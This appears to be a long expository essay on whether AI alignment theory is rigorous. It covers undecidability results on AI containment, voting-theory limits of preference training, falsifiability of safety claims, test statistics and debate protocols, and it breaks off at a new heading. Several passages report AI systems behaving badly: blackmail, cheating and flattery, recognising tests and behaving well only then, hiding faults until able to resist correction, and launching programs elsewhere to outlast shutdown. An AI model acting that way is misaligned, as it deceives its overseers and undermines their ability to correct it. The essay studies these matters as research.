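In a question on LessWrong, a newcomer with a background in AI research objected that people in alignment left basic concepts undefined, described complex problems in vague mathematical terms, and then solved them with equally vague operations. The main example was a popular introduction to agent foundations that brings in Gödel's theorem and the halting problem. The newcomer couldn't tell whether the introduction assumed that an advanced AI would be an ordinary computer program, and if so, whether that assumption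 applied to the whole argument or only to one passage.

Several people called this unfair, and one gave an example of vague reasoning that had become more exact. Researchers used to argue loosely that an AI trained for one goal might end up pursuing another, as humans did when they invented contraception. Somebody fairly new to the field didn't think the argument worked, looked into it, changed their mind and helped write a detailed paper that defined the terms. The same person admitted that nobody yet knew whether the existing formal definition of corrigibility was the one designers should want.

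Another reply suggested that a critic could make the charge precise by taking a particular paper, listing its informal assumptions, and showing that its axioms are only one of several ways to express them, or that its theorems need further conditions that it doesn't state. The off-switch game can be examined this way because it specifies what the robot believes, what the human can do and how often the human errs. Someone who thinks that people make worse mistakes about bad actions than about good ones can put in different numbers and see whether the robot still defers.

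## What do impossibility proofs about safe AI establish?

An impossibility proof requires an exact definition of what is being ruled out, so such proofs can be a sign that a theory is maturing. Many also help researchers decide what to do next, because they show that several conditions can't all hold together and researchers must choose which one to drop, as cryptographers did after Shannon's theorem about keys. The best-known impossibility proofs about safe AI come from the theory of computation and voting theory.

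### Rice's theorem

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. In a 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property, and computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

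The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether a program P stops on an input i, we write a new program T, which does two things when someone gives it a list:

1. It runs P on i and throws away the result.
2. It sorts the list.

If P stops on i, T reaches the second step and sorts every list correctly. Otherwise, T never finishes the first step and sorts nothing. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on T to determine whether P stops on i. No program can determine this for every P and i, so the checker can't exist.

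To prove the same for another property, we replace the sorting in step 2 with any program that has the property. This works if a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property. If that silent program has the property, as with "never prints a swear word", we apply the argument to the opposite property, since a checker for one is also a checker for the other. *Rice's Theorem about Undecidability*, a set of University of Washington course notes, includes a full proof and a warning to students to be careful about what the theorem covers. The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every program. An engineer can still have a checker that never approves a bad program if it may reject some good ones.

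### Harm and halting

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this style of argument to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They assumed that a perfectly reliable set of rules for keeping people safe already existed, and asked whether a program could decide, for any program and input, whether running it would harm humans. Their proof uses a program that runs another program P on an input i and then harms people. Running P is only a calculation and harms nobody, so the combined program does harm if and only if P stops. A general test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem.

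One paper concludes that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Containment here means a control that stops the machine from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. The demanding part is letting the machine act when it would do no harm, because a control could prevent all harmful actions by blocking every action.

The theorem about all programs is better supported than its application to one superintelligent machine. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could imitate any program and that its language includes an instruction to harm people. But suppose a machine simulates any program we give it, ignores instructions to act on the world, and erases the result. It can imitate every program, and we can still prove that it harms nobody. The assumption implies that some machines of this kind are impossible to classify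 as harmful or harmless, but not that a particular one is.

They illustrated how hard such questions are in practice with a contest among tiny programs called busy beavers, in which the winner writes the most symbols before it stops. At the time, the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were still unresolved. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled all the five-state cases and checked their work with a proof assistant. They used a collection of specialized methods because no general method for busy beavers exists.

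Alfonseca and colleagues argued that formal verification, the practice of proving that software meets a specification, does not get around their impossibility proof. They said it works only for restricted kinds of program, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. The language is not much of an obstacle, since Beckert, Sanders and colleagues verified a fast sorting program in Java, which can express any program. Dealing with the world is much harder, because a proof about a machine's effects needs a model of its surroundings, and the model may be wrong. That problem comes from the proof's assumptions and is unrelated to the halting problem.

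### Programs that people build to be provable

Two programs can do the same job, yet one can be much easier to prove safe. Suppose we want to put some water in an empty 20-litre tub. One program releases a litre at a time until a sensor reports that the tub is full. If the sensor breaks, the program floods the room. The other makes exactly ten passes, releasing one litre on each pass unless the sensor reports that the tub is full. It releases at most ten litres whatever the sensor reports, so it can't overfill the tub. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this proof, because the proof covers only one program, which we wrote to be easy to prove safe.

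Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) build on this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and propose assembling AI systems from parts and operations already proved safe. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network does this automatically, since it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed size. In principle someone could then check its output for every possible input, though an input of only 300 bits has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms.

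Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a less demanding method for systems that always stop. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any that fails its standard with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output meets the standard, but the designers still have to write it, which Melo and colleagues describe as the main difficulty.

It is harder to guarantee that an agent will stop. A language model stops after a fixed number of words, but a program that keeps calling the model to plan its next action may run forever. Melo and colleagues propose either a counter that ends the whole process or a growing penalty that eventually exceeds any reward the agent could get by continuing. The counter is stronger, because the penalty only gives the agent a reason to stop. Neither deals with an agent that starts another program on a different computer before it stops. Soares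 and colleagues faced the same problem with machines that their shutdown-button agent might build.

Requiring a program to stop on every input does not make alignment decidable. For any program P and input i, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs P on i for n steps, and does something harmful exactly when P has stopped by then. This second program always stops, but a general method for telling whether such programs are ever harmful would solve the halting problem. A fixed limit on the total number of steps does make the question decidable, because a program that stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols of its input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check.

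Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable system may still be misaligned, and that their paper rephrases established theorems. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. They argue that the halting problem and Gödel's theorem make misalignment inevitable, and that people should rely on a variety of competing AI agents to keep any one from dominating. But undecidability means only that no method can identify every aligned system. Many aligned systems could still exist, and people could still prove that some of them are aligned.

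Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical topics and found that openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones when other participants provoked them. This is evidence about how easily the models' stated opinions shift, but the experiments didn't test the theorem or whether a mixture of such agents would protect anybody.

### A prize for a proof

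In *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, the LessWrong user jeffs proposed a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The title refers to the Manhattan Project physicists, who calculated before the first nuclear test whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Jeffs thought a clear proof would make governments much more willing to restrict AI, and that even a failed attempt might reveal something about how to align it. A commenter pointed out that mathematical prizes normally reward either a proof or a disproof, and jeffs agreed that this one should too.

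Others asked what "impossible" would mean. One argued that a simulation of the most intelligent and moral people, running 10,000 times faster than normal, would be an aligned superintelligence, so alignment must be possible. Jeffs replied that functioning thermostats are aligned too, and that the question was whether anyone could guarantee alignment at every level of intelligence. The simulated people might cope at 10,000 times normal speed but give in to temptation at 30,000.

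The answer therefore depends on the definition. A machine that does nothing is aligned if alignment means never harming anybody, but no machine can be aligned if it means giving all people everything they want, because people want incompatible things. One commenter observed that a goal that is impossible with or without AI is a reason to choose a different goal, not to stop building AI. Jeffs expected that agreeing on the definitions would be harder than raising the $10 million.

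Several commenters expected any impossibility proof to resemble Turing's, but one argued that this would not be enough. Developers don't need a test that works on every AI, because they "just need one aligned AI". Ruling that out would require proving that nobody can ever verify even a single aligned system. That is a far stronger claim, and the commenter knew of no similar result for any other problem. Even then, a company that was 99.9 per cent sure of its system might go ahead without a proof that it was aligned. Another commenter imagined a chief executive telling a senator that the impossibility proof's assumptions didn't apply to the company's product.

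Yudkowsky, whose forecasts are among the most pessimistic in the field, doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that none of the difficulties he described would be beyond human science given 100 years and unlimited retries. He argued that people were not on course to solve them in time and on the first try, and a theorem about what is possible in principle could not settle whether he was right.

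### Arrow's theorem and training on many people's preferences

The economist Kenneth Arrow formalized the problem of combining the preferences of people who want different things. The problem arises in AI because developers often train language models on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. When raters disagree, this procedure has to combine their preferences, as a voting rule does.

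Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's 1951 theorem to this kind of training. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, and proposed four conditions:

1. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
2. The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
3. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
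4. No single person's preferences always decide the result.

He proved that with three or more options no rule can meet all four. Majority voting fails the third, for example with these preferences, which are Mishra's with the options renamed:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 45% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

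Mishra also uses a 1970 theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee both that at least two people each get to decide a private matter of their own and that an option never wins when everybody prefers the same alternative. The two requirements can conflict because people may have preferences about each other's private matters. Mishra concludes that feedback can't align one model with everybody, and recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups. The theorem is sound, but Mishra's illustration, in which two raters rank three statements about a political party, doesn't produce a conflict, because one of the statements meets every condition.

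Preferences can still be combined under Arrow's theorem, but any method must give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the theorem led to a huge literature on weakening them. The condition usually dropped is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the ranking of two answers not depend on preferences about other answers. Standard training already drops it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any reward, training ranks answers by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen alternative. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted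 share of wins matches its real share. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted share, ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

Dropping the second condition has a practical drawback. If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A ranks first. Adding a paraphrase of B that everybody likes slightly less than B then moves B into first place, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but B now wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against the paraphrase, an average of 70 per cent. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

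Nash learning from human feedback instead gives up the requirement for a collective ranking. It skips the scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other answer would beat on average, so the model may choose its answer at random. With the circular preferences in the table, it would give A half the time, B 40 per cent of the time and C 10 per cent. In the example with the paraphrase, it would always give A. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies this method with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn studied in 1984.

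Researchers are now designing training methods around such conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for simple reward models. The algorithm violates Arrow's first condition less often than the standard method and more often respects majority preferences when they form a consistent ranking. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some connections between voting theory and training are not yet settled practice.

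Mishra's application of Arrow's theorem to AI mostly restated a limit that had been known for more than 70 years. The result about the Borda rule did more to redirect research because it showed which condition existing training methods already violated, so researchers could consider giving up a different one instead. The papers based on the halting problem also identify a requirement to give up, that a checker work on every program, but people who verify software had given it up decades earlier.

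## Does alignment theory have to be falsifiable?

The newcomer on LessWrong who complained about vague mathematics also asked how anyone could falsify the field of alignment. After reading around the field, this AI researcher had begun to see it as an exercise in inventing fictional worlds. The researcher thought people left concepts undefined, made unrealistic assumptions about how AI would work, and reasoned loosely towards conclusions they already favoured.

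The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by a particular amount, so the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 could have shown it was wrong. Popper contrasted this with a popular psychological theory of his day. It could use feelings of inferiority to explain both why one man drowns a child and why another dies saving one, so nothing anybody did could count against it. Popper thought ideas outside empirical science could still be valuable. Mathematics is outside it, and so was the idea of atoms for the two thousand years before anybody could test it.

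Most of the people who answered the newcomer agreed with part of the criticism. Several said the field was at an early stage, like alchemy before chemistry, and one expected most of its current ideas to be discarded. The newcomer replied that Kuhn, whom they were citing, also thought such early work was rarely rigorous or true. A field's youth can explain why it has few results, but a field that never makes progress also looks immature, so we can't use immaturity to distinguish a young field from a failed one.

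### Refuting a vague definition

Falsifying a claim doesn't require an experiment. The newcomer agreed that a counterexample or a paradox can refute a mathematical claim, and a document can refute a historical one, but argued that no claim can be refuted until someone has specified what it means.

An old theorem about solid shapes shows the problem. Leonhard Euler observed in the 1750s that if you count the corners of a solid with flat faces, subtract the edges and add the faces, you get 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame made of four mitred bars has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Until mathematicians agreed on a definition of such solids, a defender of the formula could dismiss this or any other counterexample by saying that it wasn't really such a solid.

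The newcomer was right about definitions like that, but alignment researchers also have precise ones. Soares and colleagues specified exactly what their shutdown agent would do, so they could show that it would build an arm to press its own button. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's supposed optimality ruled out almost nothing. In both cases, people in the field were able to refute a hopeful idea only because somebody had stated it precisely.

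However, a counterexample tests only the mathematics, not whether it applies to any machine. One of the more sympathetic respondents admitted this. People can guess which mathematical problems will matter for safety and then solve them rigorously, but solving them doesn't make the guess any less doubtful. The charge of world-building is strongest against the link between the theorems and the forecasts, a link that researchers usually make in ordinary language.

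### Waiting for the data, or doing philosophy

The sympathetic respondent also pointed out that a strict follower of Popper could collect and publish data only after superintelligent machines had done something terrible, if anyone was still alive. Another person described alignment as a crash programme against a danger that might arrive soon, and said the field would be irrelevant by the time it had experimental data on superintelligence. The newcomer replied that doing something badly usually takes longer than doing it properly.

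Both commenters have a good argument for starting early, since people buy fire insurance before their house burns down. But insurers can look up how often houses burn. The urgency of a problem also doesn't make any theory of it more likely to be true, however frightening the theory is.

Others answered that much of the work is philosophy, which can be useful without being science. That seems right for work on what "agent" or "goal" means. It is a weaker defence of a confident forecast, since putting the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent makes a claim about the world.

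A fourth group compared alignment theory with the study of black holes. Physicists worked out what black holes would be like by putting extreme values into equations they had tested on ordinary stars and planets. Perhaps researchers can do the same with the mathematics of decision-making, by assuming that the AI has found the best possible plan and asking what could go wrong. A critic replied that nobody has discovered any laws of general AI to extrapolate from. The general limits on computation do apply to AI, but equally to dangerous and harmless machines.

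### Learning about machines that do not exist yet

In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi (2022) lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers normally make without noticing, and explains why each may fail for an AI far more capable than people.

| Usual assumption | Where it works | Why it may fail for a very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| The problem has known limits | A bridge designer knows the heaviest load to expect | Nobody knows a useful limit on what the AI could do |
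| Researchers can examine the thing itself | Chemists have samples | It doesn't exist yet |
| They can fail and try again | Apollo engineers broke a great many parts in testing | The first serious failure might be the last |
| Present behaviour is a guide to the future | Gas in a box | A good planner makes very unlikely outcomes happen |
| They can study it in isolation | Most laboratory physics | The AI may use whatever the simplified model leaves out |
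| It reacts simply to a push | Newton's mechanics | Like a tumour under treatment, it may find another route |

Other fields cope without some of these. Geologists can't rerun the past, and sociologists study people who react to being studied. Shimi argues that alignment researchers may have to do without all six at once, and that the failures make each other worse. For example, researchers who can't examine a machine because it doesn't exist yet would normally wait until it does, but waiting doesn't help if the first attempt has to succeed.

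The list causes as much difficulty for theorists as for experimenters. A proof usually has to assume a limit on something, such as the attacker's computing time in cryptography, and Shimi warns against assuming a limit just because it makes the proof work. All six reasons for doubt depend on the premise that future AI will be extremely good at steering the world towards its goals. Anyone who expects AI to stay well short of that can keep most of the usual assumptions, and the list gives them no reason to expect otherwise. Shimi is happy for people to argue about any of the six, and objects only when they never consider them.

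In an earlier essay, Shimi suggested borrowing methods from theoretical computer science, where researchers are used to learning about programs that nobody has written. One example is a set of theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues about the old claim that nearly all goals give an AI a reason to stay switched on. Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off or stay on and choose one of three other outcomes. The four outcomes can be ranked in 24 orders, each representing a different goal. Being switched off ranks first in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the robot has to stay on to get its first choice. "Most goals" therefore has an exact meaning, in this case three quarters, and anyone can check it or change the set-up.

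The weakness is that developers don't choose goals at random, and training might favour exactly the 6 goals counted as rare. Turner's theorems show that safe goals are scarce among all possible goals, but not how often people will end up with one.

Shimi gave a similar reading of Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Its main use is to rebut the argument that a clever enough AI would understand what we really wanted and therefore do it, since an AI could understand a wish without caring about it. Rebutting an argument for safety doesn't provide evidence of danger, but people sometimes use the thesis as though it did.

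### Evidence of absence

Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety researchers have a harder job, because they must show that a system won't do something even when people try to make it do so. If a model passes 99.9 per cent of a safety test, the 0.1 per cent it failed is the informative part.

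Claims of this kind fit Popper's criterion of falsifiability very well. "This model never explains how to make nerve gas" rules out many possible answers, and any one of them would refute it. Because no number of good answers can prove such a claim, Navaie treats every safety claim as a guess that has to survive severe tests, meaning tests that would probably have exposed a failure if there were one.

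We can put numbers on "probably". If a system fails on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

A system that fails once in a thousand trials will pass 100 of them about 90 per cent of the time, so 100 passes tell us very little. It will pass 3,000 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 5 per cent gives pn ≈ 3, so if testers see no failures in n trials, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that

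p < 3/n.

Testers need about three million trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million trials. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high, because a service that handles a billion requests a day could meet that standard and fail almost a thousand times a day.

Regulators of commercial aircraft aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by flying would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because nobody has comparable failure records for AI or a full list of the ways it can fail.

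The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose one request in ten million contains an odd phrase that always makes the system fail. A random sample of three million requests has about a 74 per cent chance of missing the phrase, but an attacker who discovers it can put it in every request and make the system fail every time. In a well-known study that Nguyen cites, image classifiers recognised cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach. Testing on another million cows in fields would not have revealed the problem. More tests of any number also won't reveal the failures of a model that can recognise a test and behaves well only then.

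Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, and proposes the more modest goal that researchers record their evidence so that outsiders can reconstruct, attack and correct a safety claim. Researchers seldom make this easy now. Navaie examined ten alignment papers, nearly all of them experimental, and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers is a small sample, and finding none in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per cent. Even so, if the sample is at all typical, independent checking can't be normal practice.

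### Does theory fill the gap?

Aircraft engineers get to one in a billion by combining tests with theory. Suppose a plane has two computers, either of which can fly it alone, and each runs for 100,000 hours in testing without a fault. By the 3/n rule, each fails less than 3 times in 100,000 hours. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is less than

(3/100,000)² = 9/10,000,000,000,

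which is just under one in a billion. The engineers have replaced three billion hours of testing with 200,000 hours and a multiplication.

The calculation is valid only if the two computers fail independently. If a bug in software they share stops both together once in a million hours, the true failure rate is about a thousand times higher than the calculated one, and testing each computer for 100,000 hours would probably not reveal it. The theory therefore closes most of the gap only by assuming independence. It is still very useful, because engineers can investigate that assumption directly. They can look for a shared power supply, or have separate teams write the two programs.

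Proofs about neural networks involve the same trade-off. Suppose somebody proves that a classifier will still recognise a particular photograph of a stop sign if any of its pixels get slightly lighter or darker. With 1,000 pixels and only three brightness levels for each, the proof covers about 10⁴⁷⁷ images, far more than anybody could test, but it doesn't cover a sticker on the sign. Nguyen considers such proofs a possible way to rely less on testing, but reports that they either are hard to extend to modern networks or work only where people can say precisely what counts as correct.

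A theory therefore helps with evidence of absence only when its assumptions are easier to check than the safety claim itself. This is true for the two computers but mostly not for the off-switch game, whose theorem assumes a robot whose goal is already whatever the human wants. Finding out whether a real machine has that goal is about as hard as finding out whether it is safe.

### Alchemy

Yudkowsky and Soares think the whole AI industry lacks the theory it needs. Chapter 11 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" and, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*, is about how AI companies approach the alignment of superintelligence.

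The comparison rests mainly on how companies make AI. They grow it by training and find out afterwards what they have made. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also on the book's website, uses the chatbot Grok as an example. Elon Musk wanted a truth-seeking AI and got one he described as "too eager to please and be manipulated". It sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and the company eventually had to tell it not to look up his opinions. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts AI companies with rocket scientists, who can calculate a precise route to a place nobody has visited. Their spacecraft still crash sometimes, as the Mars Polar Lander seems to have done.

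Yudkowsky and Soares don't think AI has to stay like this. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another supplement to the book, recalls that eminent scientists once thought chemistry and physics could never explain life, and argues that intelligence shows the kind of regularity that usually has an explanation. For example, some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests a stable calculation in their heads. Solomonoff's work has also made some progress by giving an exact meaning to the idea that one hypothesis is simpler than another. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that systems like ChatGPT might remain hard to understand even after decades of study.

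Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, takes the alchemy charge seriously but asks why nobody makes it against medicine, where doctors also use treatments they don't fully understand. One difference is that biologists can usually tell whether a question is about molecules, cells or organs, while a network's odd behavior might come from a few neurons, the way the layers interact, the training data, the training method or some mixture of these. The other difference is that networks learn features that people can't readily interpret, whereas chemists have formulas for their molecules.

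Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigor in AI. Conceptual rigor means using clear terms, epistemic rigor means establishing why things happen and when they will happen again, and operational rigor means building systems that reliably perform well. Deep learning has advanced mostly through operational rigor, because developers can train a system to improve a measurable score without understanding how it does so. Nguyen thinks this may be enough to produce general intelligence. It won't be enough for alignment, where people first have to decide what the system must never do, and then need to know whether it will keep its intended goals outside its training conditions.

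### Is the case for doom falsifiable?

Yudkowsky and Soares accuse AI developers of bad science, and some developers say the same of them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the book's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" and its method closer to theology than to science. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument deserves a reply on its merits. They want a theory of how training shapes motives to make predictions about systems people can already examine, which doesn't require seeing an actual murderous superintelligence. They complain that this theory only explains events afterwards.

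The book's main claim is that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. This technically meets Popper's criterion, since building one that didn't would refute the claim. But if the claim is true, nobody will survive to record the result. The decisive test of the rival view, that developers can keep AI safe by fixing problems as they appear, would come at the same moment.

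The useful disagreement is about what we can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as very weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Yet they also list cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models as what their theory predicts. These positions are compatible if misbehaviour is stronger evidence than good behaviour, but good behaviour must still count against their theory. Suppose their theory gives a 30 per cent chance that a new model will misbehave in some striking way, and the rival theory gives 10 per cent. A model that misbehaves then multiplies the odds in favour of their theory by 3, and a well-behaved one multiplies them by 70/90, or about 0.78. It would take between four and five well-behaved models to offset one that misbehaved. Neither side has published such probabilities in advance.

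Barnett and colleagues also argue that the bad cases look human rather than alien, and that models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became much easier to control because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. They expect a long middle stage in which AI, rather like Microsoft, can't take over the world but can't simply be switched off either. Developers could keep learning from mistakes during that stage. This is the best reason to think that experiments will be enough, but it would fail if an AI had reasons to hide its faults until it was strong enough to resist correction. Some models also now recognise tests, so their good behaviour in them is weaker evidence than GPT-1's was.

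### An experimental science in the making

The clearest signs of a maturing science are scaling laws, which describe how a network's prediction error falls as its makers use more data and computing power. They are better evidence than a record of successful repairs because developers can measure the trend on small models, predict the result of a larger run, and then check the prediction. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls by a fifth whenever computing power rises tenfold. Three tenfold increases should then leave about half of it, since 0.8³ is 0.51. According to Nguyen, actual scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude, though researchers keep revising their exact form. The mathematics of infinitely wide networks has also let people predict how some training settings should change as a model grows. Researchers who trace behaviour to particular parts of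 a network hope to explain what causes these regularities, but several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and people tend to propose them after seeing it.

Measuring safety is harder than measuring prediction error. A scaling law can forecast exactly how well a model will predict the next word without indicating whether the model will lie. The LessWrong newcomer mocny-chlapik has made much the same complaint about experimental work as about theory, that AI researchers like to reduce a complicated idea such as safety to a single number.

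Chemists had a theory closer to what alignment researchers want. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of undiscovered elements, including one with a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered that element, gallium, and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev told him to purify his sample and try again, and the second measurement was 5.9.

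## How do the current theoretical programmes measure up?

Nobody in AI safety has yet predicted anything as exactly as Mendeleev predicted gallium. But at least five research programmes, all active in 2025 and 2026, make claims precise enough for the four tests.

### Two AIs and a judge

Developers increasingly train AI on tasks whose results people can't easily check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting two AIs argue about an answer in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, which training rewards. The researchers hoped honest arguments would win.

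Suppose the judge can recognise checkmate but is otherwise bad at chess, and wants to know whether White can force mate within 40 moves. Alice says yes and Bob says no. Alice then plays White, Bob plays Black, and the judge looks at the final position. If both play perfectly, White delivers mate within 40 moves exactly when White can force it. The judge can therefore answer a question about some 10¹²⁰ lines of play by checking the final position of one game.

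The general theorem is about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. If the debaters play perfectly, and the debate's length and the judge's working time are both feasible, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE and no others. A judge who only reads one AI's written evidence can settle only problems whose answers come with something easy to check, such as a completed sudoku grid.

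The judge can also get away with reading very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made of s simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts the result or points to one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which takes at most

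log₂ s + 3

yes-or-no answers. For a billion gates that is about 33.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Both theorems assume debaters who can work out anything. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how debate can fail when they can't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them. He knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, so he loses the debate even though Alice is lying.

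In the 2025 protocol, Bob now only has to give each claim a probability, and Alice has to say where he is wrong and whether his figure is too high or too low. Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably pick a true claim, where Bob is off by ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and repeats the trick, he will be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so it will be very small.

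The disadvantage is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument, if it is too delicate. Her argument has to be stable, meaning that for some modest number ρ,

if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to destroy her majority, which is one in four, so ρ is 4. If she had 50 studies out of 99, one wrong study would destroy it, and ρ would be 50. People already distrust arguments like the second when each piece of evidence is a bit doubtful, so the requirement is quite natural.

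*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simpler protocol. Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks one of her sub-claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters, and they debate it in the same way. If Alice is lying about the 60 studies, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim. With d levels of argument, his chance of ending on a false claim that the judge can check is at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels like the one above, where ρ is 4, that is 1/64. Running the debate 300 times would therefore catch Alice about 99 per cent of the time. This would need 300 human judgements, while the full argument contains 729,000 (90³) claims at the bottom level.

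The new protocol also makes honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 guarantee held only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend in a complicated way on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol can't do fundamentally better than ρᵈ if it can only put questions to the judge, without using any information about how the judge's answers relate to one another. Extending debate to more problems would therefore mean changing that assumption.

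Debate does best on the test of later use. Theorists designed each protocol in response to a specific failure of an earlier one, and they are now also developing alternatives. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends the older idea of a single AI that answers a checker's questions and takes its setting from a 2024 debate paper. Debate has had more trouble with validity. The first version of the 2025 paper defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, which made its main theorem false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, became co-authors, and then helped write the improved protocol.

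The theorems on debate treat human judgement as a fixed list of answers to simple questions, and count a debate as a success if it reaches the conclusion those answers support. These definitions don't cover a tired judge who changes his mind, or an AI that argues honestly in every debate but does something harmful when acting on its own. On training, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that work in this area usually assumes the problem's structure is simple enough for the AI's answer to be certified, and argues that theorists should put learning at the centre.

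Experiments give debate some support. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models read a story and then debated questions about it in front of human judges who hadn't read it. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Li and colleagues note that developers have also trained models for mathematics with a similar method, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This evidence shows that the general idea is useful, but not that a trained model plays anything like the perfect strategy in the theorems.

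### Proofs about a model of the world

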